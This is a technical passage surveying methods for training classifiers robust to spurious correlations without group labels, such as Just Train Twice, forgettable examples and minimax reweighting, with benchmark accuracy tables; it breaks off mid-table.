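Group DRO requires group labels, which can be expensive to collect. For CivilComments, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no group labels for training. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, treats that model's mistakes as a rough list of minority examples, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training.

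### The two training runs

The method has four steps:

1. Train a first model on the whole training set by average-loss training, and stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Run this model on the training set and collect the examples it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Make a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again by average-loss training, and discard the first.

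With $\ell_i$ as the loss on example $i$, the second model minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives average-loss training. Every example in $E$ gets the same weight, whether the first model got it narrowly or badly wrong.

The first model's training has to stop early. If it trained to the end, a large network would fit every example, so $E$ would be empty and the second run would repeat the first. The method relies on the period when the model has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions. If training stops too soon, the model also gets many ordinary examples wrong. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side.

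Lokhande and colleagues count this as a weakness of two-stage methods in general. The second stage inherits the errors of the first, and the right stopping time has to be found again for every new dataset. The best settings varied a lot: $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ on CelebA, and $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$ on MultiNLI and CivilComments.

The second model also needs regularization, because example weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did best with the strongest of the three $\ell_2$ penalties that Liu and colleagues tried, while average-loss training did best with the weakest.

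### Accuracy on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the method with average-loss training, CVaR, group DRO and Learning from Failure, an earlier method that trains two networks side by side. They tuned all the methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, except that they took the group DRO figures for the first three datasets from Sagawa and colleagues. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

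| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO (uses training group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
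| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

Just Train Twice has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that train without group labels. On average it closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. It also lowers average accuracy on every dataset, by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 on CelebA. Group DRO, which uses group labels, has higher average and worst-group accuracy on the first three datasets, so training without the labels does lead to lower accuracy there.

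### What the error set contains

The error set is a very noisy list of minority examples. Liu and colleagues compared it with the true group labels. They defined the worst group as the one on which average-loss training had the lowest test accuracy. Recall is the share of that group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

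| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training data | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

Only one fifth of the upweighted photographs in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is in the error set. We can use these rates to estimate the make-up of the error set and the effect of $\lambda=100$ on the weights.

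| Group | Training photographs | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds, which appear in only 23% of the training photographs, so the first model makes errors on the rarer label as well as on unusual backgrounds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

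Another experiment used the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that contradict the shortcut. If the method worked only by finding such examples, this should be the ideal error set, but worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. Much of the method's benefit on these datasets therefore seems to come from balancing the labels.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the particular examples matter. They replaced each photograph in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group and got 86.0%, almost the same as before. The mix of groups therefore matters more than which photographs in each group get the extra weight, and the method gains little from picking out the hardest ones within a group.

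Worst-group accuracy did fall with a looser swap, in which replacements only had to match on whether the photograph followed the shortcut, so a landbird on land could replace a waterbird on water. Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the method finds informative examples, but acknowledge that the balance of labels may have changed. A change in label balance fits the numbers better, since nearly all the shortcut-following photographs in the error set show waterbirds, while about 77% of a random draw from all shortcut-following photographs would show landbirds.

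MultiNLI is the hardest case for the method. The first model gets about 30% of the training pairs wrong, and the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis) is only 2.2 times as common among these errors as in all the data. Multiplying the weight of the errors by 6 therefore raises this group's share of the total weight only from 1.0% to 1.7%. This may be why the gain on MultiNLI is much smaller than on the image datasets.

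The good result on CivilComments has a simpler explanation than the first model finding minority examples. Each of the eight groups of toxic comments is about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and each of the eight non-toxic groups is at most a tenth as common. A first model that classifies almost every comment as non-toxic would produce this pattern. The second model's training then gives toxic comments much more weight, whichever identity they mention. Liu and colleagues point out that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

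### Fixed and recomputed error sets

Like Just Train Twice, CVaR needs no group labels, but it barely improves on average-loss training on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues suspected this is because CVaR chooses its high-loss examples again at every step, while Just Train Twice chooses them once.

To test this, they made Just Train Twice more like CVaR. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and built the error set as usual, but then replaced that set every $K$ epochs with the second model's current errors. They retuned all the settings for each $K$.

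| Epochs between updates ($K$) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Updating the error set frequently clearly hurt performance, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs matched or slightly exceeded the fixed set's 86.7%. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a fixed error set is critical, at least on Waterbirds, therefore goes a little beyond the results. The weights may only need to stay fixed long enough for the model to learn from them.

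Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that once the second model learns the upweighted waterbirds on land, they drop out of the error set and lose 99% of their weight. The model would then gradually return to relying on the background, get the same photographs wrong and have to learn them again.

The set of examples that CVaR picked during training swung in this way. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up between 1% and 10% of CVaR's high-loss set, compared with 19% of the fixed error set. At some points CVaR upweighted as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the set shrank steadily.

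On CelebA, CVaR worked best with $\alpha=0.00852$, which makes the high-loss set exactly as large as the smallest group. This set had slightly better precision than Just Train Twice's error set, but it was so small that it contained only 13% of the worst group, while the error set contained nearly 95%. The comparison on Waterbirds is less complete, because Liu and colleagues tried only $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, all far above 0.012, the fraction of photographs that show waterbirds on land.

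### Learning from Failure

In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues train two networks at the same time. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and the second trains mostly on the examples that the first can't fit. Instead of stopping the first network early, they change its loss to

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ goes to 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.5$, an example at $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its usual gradient, but one at $p=0.01$ keeps only 10%. The network therefore keeps learning from examples it already gets right and mostly ignores the rest. Other researchers had proposed this loss for training on data with wrong labels, where ignoring the examples that don't fit is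 the aim.

The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy with a weight on each example. If $\ell_B$ is the first network's cross-entropy on an example and $\ell_D$ the second's, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

Suppose the first network gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on a shortcut-following image, and the second gives it 0.8. The losses are 0.01 and 0.22, so the weight is about 0.04. On a minority image where the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, the losses are 4.6 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.87. Unlike those in Just Train Twice, the weights change throughout training, but they depend partly on a network that is never trained to learn the exceptions.

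On the coloured digits with a 99% match between colour and digit, this raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 50.3% to 74.0%, slightly above the 71.3% that group DRO reached with full group labels. With a 99.5% match, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Nam and colleagues also used small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the same type of corruption in 99% of the images of each kind. Accuracy there rose from 22.7% to 41.4%.

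The modified loss is essential. When the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9% on the digits, no better than average-loss training, and 25.2% on the corrupted photographs. With ordinary cross-entropy, the first network also partly learns the real cue, so its losses no longer separate the two kinds of example. Just Train Twice uses ordinary cross-entropy for its first model, so it has to rely on early stopping to limit how much of the real cue that model learns.

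The method did less well in Liu and colleagues' comparison. It beat average-loss training by 30 points on the worst group of CelebA but by only 1.4 on CivilComments. The best $q$ they found for CivilComments was 0.00001, which makes the loss nearly identical to cross-entropy. They argue that updating two networks in alternation tends to destabilise training. The artificial datasets were also a favourable test, because at least 95% of their training images followed a single, very easy shortcut.

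### Forgettable examples

Just Train Twice selects the examples to upweight using a single snapshot of the first model. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the whole course of training. An example is forgettable if the model classifies it correctly at some point and wrongly later, or never classifies it correctly. Finding these examples only requires recording which examples the model classifies correctly after each epoch.

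Their first model is deliberately weak. The simplest version averages the word vectors of each sentence, which discards word order. After five epochs on MultiNLI, its accuracy on held-out data was 64.0%, and 63,390 of the 392,703 training examples were forgettable. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so the pattern disappears. Word overlap, which is usually higher for entailments, is higher for non-entailments in this group.

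Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on all the data, then for three more on only the forgettable examples, with a smaller learning rate. They used the same procedure on FEVER and on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases.

| Training data | Typical accuracy, before and after | Test set for the shortcut | Accuracy there, before and after |
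|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.4% → 83.1% | HANS | 62.9% → 70.5% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 90.9% → 89.0% | PAWS | 34.5% → 48.8% |
| FEVER | 86.1% → 87.1% | FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7% → 61.0% |

An extra round of training on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%, so the gain doesn't come from longer training. Training on BERT's own forgettable examples also helped, but less (68.9%). The procedure worked on stronger models too. It raised XLNet-large, another pretrained language model, from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS.

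Choosing the examples with the highest final loss gave worse results than choosing them by forgetting, both on HANS and on MultiNLI itself. It also requires a cut-off, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that finding the best cut-off would require looking at the out-of-distribution test data. Forgetting needs no cut-off, but it still requires choosing a weak model.

The choice of weak model matters because it determines which shortcut the method corrects. The forgettable examples of the word-averaging model did not improve accuracy on the hard part of MultiNLI, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead took the forgettable examples from a model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on those pairs rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. But someone who knows to build a hypothesis-only model already has a good idea of what the shortcut is.

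The first round on the full data is also necessary. BERT fine-tuned only on the word-averaging model's forgettable examples reached 68.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 79.9% for a random set of the same size. Fine-tuned only on its own 17,748 forgettable examples, it reached 49.6%, compared with 74.7% for a random set. Just Train Twice avoids this problem by keeping all the training examples in the second run.

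### Group labels for tuning

The main objection to Just Train Twice is that it still depends on group labels. Training doesn't use them, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the penalty. They also measured worst-group accuracy when these were chosen by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
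|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three have lower worst-group accuracy than plain average-loss training tuned for worst-group accuracy (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy tends to lead to weaker penalties and longer training, and reweighting stops working under those conditions. Labelling the groups in a validation set has a cost, and it also requires someone to know what the shortcut is, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

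Just Train Twice argues that the validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of it (119 photographs) gave 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 photographs) still gave 82.2%. Far fewer labels are needed with a smaller set, but one must still know what the shortcut is.

If some group labels are available anyway, it may be better to train on them. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) first train a network to minimize average loss and choose its settings by average accuracy. They then retrain only its last layer, using group DRO on half of the labelled validation set, and use the other half to select the final model. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. These figures are 1.0 to 7.4 points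 higher than those Liu and colleagues report for Just Train Twice. (One table in the paper gives Just Train Twice 88.1% on CelebA, apparently a misprint for 81.1%.) With only a twentieth of the validation labels and some extra tuning, the method still reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA.

The retraining works well only on examples the network hasn't seen. In a separate test with labels from the Waterbirds training set, Nguyen and colleagues got 89.6% when they held back 30% of the data for the last layer, but 75.2% when they retrained it on the same data as the rest of the network. Their explanation is that the network has memorised the minority examples it trained on, so its internal features for them generalise poorly to new ones. The method weakens the case for Just Train Twice whenever a labelled validation set exists, since it makes better use of the same labels and needs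 less tuning.

In an August 2026 reply, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar tries to do without group labels altogether. Kumar argues that they are needed to find the right stopping time, and so looks for minority examples after training has finished. The losses no longer separate the groups by then, but if the network has fitted the minority examples one by one, a small change to the image should change its predictions on them more easily. Kumar blurs every training photograph and flags those whose predicted label changes.

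On Waterbirds, Kumar's method flagged about 70% of the photographs in each of the two groups that contradict the shortcut (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The error set of Just Train Twice includes 87.5% of the waterbirds on land but only a little over a third of the landbirds on water. Kumar then divides each class into flagged and unflagged examples and retrains, sampling equally from the four sets. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling by the true groups.

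The evidence for this is still limited. Kumar reports one run on one dataset, tried only one amount of blur, and made no matched comparison with Just Train Twice, whose published figure is about 6 points higher. The blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it probably leaves the background recognisable. It may suit this shortcut better than others, and choosing a suitable change for another dataset could again require knowing its shortcut.

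### As a baseline in 2026

Just Train Twice is still a standard baseline. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) compared it with six other baselines and their own method on five text datasets. Their method uses a language model to write extra training examples for clusters where some labels are scarce. The groups in these datasets are mostly topics, companies or sources, so the comparison measures performance on neglected subgroups more than resistance to a known shortcut.

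With DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer pretrained model than BERT, the results were mixed. Just Train Twice had the highest worst-group score of any baseline on CrossNER, a dataset for finding names in specialised texts (62.5%), and tied for the highest on a set of business reviews (79.4%). It had the lowest score of all on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset (52.0%), and on RE3D, a small set of security documents (57.8%). Rao and colleagues' method beat it on all five datasets.

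Most of these rankings changed when Rao and colleagues repeated the tests with ModernBERT-base. Just Train Twice went from last to first among the baselines on RE3D, and from second-lowest to first on a set of tweets about disasters, where it also beat the new method by 0.7 points. On the business reviews it dropped to second-lowest. Its ranking seems to depend on the underlying model as much as on the dataset. Rao and colleagues don't report results for plain average-loss training, so it is unclear how much Just Train Twice improved on it in either case.

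## Minimax training: a second network chooses the example weights

Just Train Twice fixes the set of examples to upweight before its second run. In minimax training, a second network, called the auxiliary, keeps changing the example weights while the learner, the model meant for the task, is trained. The learner is trained to lower the weighted loss and the auxiliary to raise it, mainly by moving weight to examples that the learner gets wrong. Like CVaR, this method requires no group labels for training. But CVaR sets an example's weight from its loss alone, while the auxiliary computes the weight from the example's content and label, so similar examples tend to get similar weights.

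### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) proposed this design in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They wanted classifiers that work well for every demographic group even though law or privacy rules keep race and sex out of the training data. Their auxiliary, which they call an adversary, has parameters $\phi$. It takes an example's features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ and outputs a number $g_\phi(x_i,y_i)$ between 0 and 1, which should be high in regions where the learner makes many errors. The paper calls such a region computationally identifiable if some function from a given class can pick it out from the features and the label. A simple function can't pick out random label errors, because they have no pattern in common.

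The learner minimises a weighted loss and the adversary maximises it. Without some limit on the weights this problem has no solution, since doubling every weight doubles the loss. Lahoti and colleagues therefore rescale the adversary's outputs:

$$w_i = 1+n\,\frac{g_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the batch or dataset. The second term averages 1, so the adversary can give an example more weight only by taking it from others. The added 1 keeps every example in training.

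A larger adversary can divide the data more finely. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers, and a linear one worked best on their small datasets.

Lahoti and colleagues measured each group's AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the worst group's AUC rose from 0.867 with average-loss training to 0.881 with adversarial weighting. On a law school admissions dataset, it rose from 0.790 to 0.798. Overall AUC also rose by about 0.01 on both. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the worst group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658. The researchers suspect noisy labels there. They also found that a linear model could predict race from the remaining features and the label with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% and 94% on the other two datasets. If the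 features reveal little about the groups, the adversary can't easily identify which examples to upweight.

On the Adult dataset, the linear adversary gave high weights to misclassified examples, but also to all the high earners (23% of the data), even those the learner classified correctly. It had partly learned to balance the two labels, as Just Train Twice also seems to do.

### Adversaries with a distance penalty

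Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used a small generative language model as the adversary. It assigns a probability to each sentence together with its label. They first fit it to the training data, then adjusted it during training to make high-loss examples more probable. An example's weight is its new probability divided by its original one. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, keeps the adversary close to the training data.

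Training the two networks together is unstable. Michel and colleagues tried it on a toy problem with two domains, one 50 times as common as the other. Without a limit on the adversary, training diverged every time and accuracy ended at about 50%. An approximate KL limit gave 58% accuracy on the worse domain, but results varied widely between runs. A more stable approximation of the adversary's objective gave 64%, and results varied little between runs.

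Their main test used film reviews with "so ," added to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. Average-loss training reached 2.2% worst-group accuracy. The generative adversary reached 35.0%, compared with 28.1% for weights that depend only on each example's loss and 67.7% for group DRO with the true groups.

In a simpler version, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the generative model with an ordinary network that gives each example a score $h_i$. The weights are

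$$w_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{h_j}}$$

and the adversary maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\ln w_i$$

The second sum penalises uneven weights, and a large $\tau$ keeps them nearly equal. This method raised worst-group accuracy on the film reviews to 50.7%. On a dataset of toxic tweets, worst-group accuracy reached 53.5%, close to the 55.2% of group DRO and far above the 19.6% of average-loss training. The gains on images were smaller. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.3% to 73.5% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 55.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 85.6% and 89.2% respectively.

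Michel and colleagues got these results without using group labels, even to choose settings. They saved the adversary after every epoch, used each saved adversary to weight the validation errors, and picked the model whose highest weighted error was lowest. They introduced this selection rule in the 2021 paper, where it gave about 32% worst-group validation accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 0% when selecting by average accuracy and 51% when selecting with group labels. Just Train Twice, by contrast, depends heavily on group labels for tuning.

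The main drawback is the cost of training a second network that is often about as large as the learner.

### The learner and the auxiliary in language inference

Korakakis and Vlachos applied the idea to natural language inference with a much smaller second network. Their objection to earlier methods is that a weak or briefly trained model picks the examples to upweight, on the assumption that the learner will rely on the same shortcuts. They cite evidence that such models often reduce the weight of examples the learner needs. Minimax training avoids this assumption by using the learner's own loss:

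$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The learner $f_\theta$ is BERT-base. The auxiliary $g_\phi$ is a three-layer network whose input is an average of pretrained word vectors (lists of 300 numbers, one list for each word), along with the label. Its output passes through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Training works as follows:

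1. Train the learner alone for three epochs by average-loss training, so that it picks up the shortcuts before the auxiliary starts.
2. Draw a batch, and compute the auxiliary's output and the learner's loss for each example.
3. Divide the outputs by their mean so that they average 1, and then add 1 to each.
4. Update the learner to lower the weighted loss.
5. Update the auxiliary to raise it, and return to step 2.

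Step 3 gives the same weights as Lahoti and colleagues' formula. At test time the learner works alone.

### Four losses in a batch

The table shows the effect of each choice on a batch of four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 3.0. It gives the weights that maximize the weighted loss under different rules.

| Rule for the weights | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 3.0 | Weighted loss |
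|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Mean of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Mean of 1, then add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16.0 |
| Mean of 1, then add 1, with the last two weights equal | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11.4 |

Without normalisation, the second network can increase the total loss by raising any weight, because every loss is positive. It therefore raises all the weights to their maximum, and the learner is back to training on the average loss.

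Normalisation makes the weights compete. An auxiliary that could choose any weights would put everything on the hardest example, and the learner would get nothing from the other three. With the added constant, the hardest example gets five of the eight units of weight. For a batch of $n$ examples, dividing the weighted loss by the total weight gives

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\ell_i=\frac12\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\frac12\max_i\ell_i$$

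so the learner would minimise half the mean loss plus half the highest loss in the batch. That would be a poor objective for data with label errors.

A small auxiliary can't single out one example so precisely, because its only inputs are averaged word vectors and a label. Two pairs with the same label get the same weight if they differ only in word order within each sentence. In the last row of the table, the auxiliary can't distinguish the two hardest examples, so they share the extra weight.

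The auxiliary's limited capacity seems to define the worst case. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set is the set of weightings this network can produce. This is a deduction from the arithmetic, not a claim made by Korakakis and Vlachos, though Lahoti and colleagues come close to it when they say that the adversary's complexity controls how fine the upweighting is. If it is right, minimax training still depends on assumptions about the shortcut, because choosing the auxiliary's inputs and size also determines, perhaps unintentionally, which patterns of error it can find.

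### Accuracy on three tasks

Korakakis and Vlachos compared their method with several others that also use a second model. One is the product of experts, which multiplies the learner's predicted probability for each label by that of a model that relies on the shortcut, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The learner trains on the loss of this combined prediction. Suppose there are two labels and the learner gives each 50%. If the shortcut model gives the true label 95%, the combined probability is also 95% and the loss is only 0.05, so the learner has little to gain from the example. If the shortcut model gives the true label 5%, the loss is 3.0. This makes the learner concentrate on examples whose labels the shortcut doesn't predict. At test time, the learner makes predictions by itself.

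Building the shortcut model normally requires knowing the shortcut. One variant avoids this by training a very small BERT model on all the data, on the assumption that a weak model will learn mostly shortcuts. Self-debiasing instead trains its shortcut model on only a small fraction of the data.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For each task, the typical test set comes first and the test set for the shortcut second.

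| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | Quora Question Pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 84.4 | 62.6 | 85.7 | 55.1 | 90.8 | 36.0 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut | 84.2 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 66.2 | – | – |
| Product of experts, weak model | 83.2 | 67.9 | 85.3 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Self-debiasing | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| Forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 | 87.1 | 61.0 | 89.0 | 48.8 |
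| Minimax training | 83.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 53.7 |

Minimax training gains 10.2 points on HANS, 7.4 on FEVER-Symmetric and 17.7 on PAWS, and loses 0.3 to 2.9 points of typical accuracy. It scores highest on HANS. A product of experts built for the known shortcut does better on FEVER-Symmetric, and self-debiasing does better on PAWS but loses 5.6 points of typical accuracy. The figures for the competing methods come from their own papers, so small differences in this table don't mean much.

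The gains also leave a lot of room for improvement. Guessing would score 50% on HANS. PAWS has two possible answers, and a model that scores 53.7% on it gets almost half of the pairs wrong.

Minimax training also improved larger models. HANS accuracy rose from 71.6% to 77.3% for BERT-large, from 74.9% to 79.1% for RoBERTa-large and from 76.1% to 78.6% for XLNet-large. XLNet-large started with the highest accuracy and gained the least. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got a larger gain from the same model with forgettable examples, so minimax training isn't always the better of the two methods. On PAWS, all three models gained 18 to 19 points and ended between 56% and 63%.

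The evidence for better generalisation beyond these shortcuts is weaker. Korakakis and Vlachos trained BERT-base on SNLI and tested it on seven other sets. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 75.2% on SciTail, a set of science questions, and from 58.7% to 61.9% on a set about the roles that people and things play in an event. On the other five sets, accuracy changed by less than one point, and on one of them it fell slightly. These five included SNLI-hard, which tests for shortcuts in the hypothesis, where accuracy rose from 81.1% to 81.8%. An auxiliary that helps a lot against word overlap may therefore help little against a different shortcut.

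They also tried question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. On two test sets designed to mislead the model, the F1 score rose from 54.1 to 57.4 and from 59.0 to 62.1, while the score on ordinary questions fell from 88.7 to 86.5.

In a last experiment, Korakakis and Vlachos planted an artificial shortcut by putting a label at the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In training, this was the true label with some chosen probability and otherwise a random one, while in the test set it was always random. As the planted label became more reliable in training, accuracy fell rapidly with average-loss training and much less with minimax training.

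### What the ablations found

Removing the constant from step 3 lets the auxiliary reduce an example's weight to almost zero. Typical accuracy then fell from 83.6% to 80.1% on MNLI, and accuracy on HANS fell from 72.8% to 69.9%. Scores also fell from 87.9% to 83.8% on Quora Question Pairs and from 53.7% to 51.3% on PAWS. Training on the easy examples evidently still helps the learner.

Korakakis and Vlachos also inverted the weights, so that the example that should have had the highest weight got the lowest, and so on. Accuracy dropped to 59.6% on HANS, three points below average-loss training, and to 31.2% on PAWS. Typical accuracy was almost the same as with average-loss training. This is good evidence that the auxiliary's ranking of the examples matters, since inverting it keeps the same spread of weights.

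The length of the first stage also matters. HANS accuracy was high when this ordinary training lasted two or three epochs and lower when it was shorter or longer. Just Train Twice has a similar window for training its first model, probably for the same reason.

Adding hidden layers to the auxiliary improved HANS accuracy up to a point, while typical accuracy fell slightly at first and then more sharply. Without a test set for the shortcut, one would have to guess the size of the auxiliary and the length of the first stage. A stopping rule like Michel and colleagues' might help, but it evaluates models against saved adversaries, so it could miss a shortcut that no adversary had found.

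Korakakis and Vlachos report that larger auxiliaries also tend to raise all the weights to their maximum. This is puzzling because, with normalised weights, it would lower the weighted loss. In the batch of four, equal weights of 2 give a total of 8.0, compared with 16.0 when the extra weight goes to the hardest example. A possible explanation is that the auxiliary's update ignores the normalisation, as it does in the algorithm printed in the paper. Every positive loss would then raise its own weight, with higher losses raising it faster, until all the weights reached the maximum. In that case, the uneven weights would depend partly on stopping training before that point, and the auxiliary's capacity would only partly define the worst case.

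To check that loss is a useful signal, Korakakis and Vlachos sorted some MNLI examples by hand into easy ones (entailments with high word overlap) and hard ones (non-entailments with high overlap). Averaged over training, losses were mostly low for the easy examples and mostly high for the hard ones. This confirms the lag that Tu and colleagues found, but it compares only two chosen categories, so we can't tell from it how many other examples also have high losses.

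At the end of training, the auxiliary's weights on MNLI formed two clusters. The high-weight pairs that Korakakis and Vlachos list contradict the overlap shortcut. One is a contradiction with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". It appears twice, with weights of 3.34 and 3.41, which may differ because normalisation makes a weight depend on the rest of the batch. The list of low-weight pairs is less convincing, because two of its four entailments are mislabelled. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". If those labels are in the training data, the auxiliary gave low weights to examples that teach the shortcut, as it should, but it can't have detected the label errors, because its input doesn't include word order.

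### Changing weights and fixed weights

Korakakis and Vlachos criticise Just Train Twice and similar methods for using fixed weights that ignore how the learner changes during training. But Just Train Twice did clearly worse on Waterbirds when its error set was recomputed often. Several plausible reasons could explain why changing weights don't cause this problem in minimax training.

Example weights change less in minimax training than when an error set determines them. A photograph that drops out of the error set loses nearly all its weight at once. In minimax training no weight falls below 1, and the highest in Korakakis and Vlachos's list is 3.7, so an example that fell from the highest weight to the lowest would still keep over a quarter of its weight. The changes are also gradual, because each update moves the auxiliary's parameters only a little. Because the auxiliary responds to patterns,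 an example that the learner has just learned can keep a high weight as long as similar examples are still hard.

In a 2022 paper, Michel and colleagues trained a linear learner on a toy problem with one very rare domain, and let the adversary take extra gradient steps between the learner's updates. Accuracy on the worse domain fell as the adversary took more steps, and it fell further with larger adversaries. An adversary that takes extra steps follows the learner's current losses more closely, as does an error set that is recomputed often. How fast the example weights change may therefore matter more than whether they change at all, although a linear toy model is limited evidence about BERT.

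It is also unclear whether changing weights help much. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, 2025) ran minimax training and Just Train Twice on the same tasks with BERT-base, averaging over five runs.

| Test set | Average-loss training | Just Train Twice | Minimax training |
|---|---|---|---|
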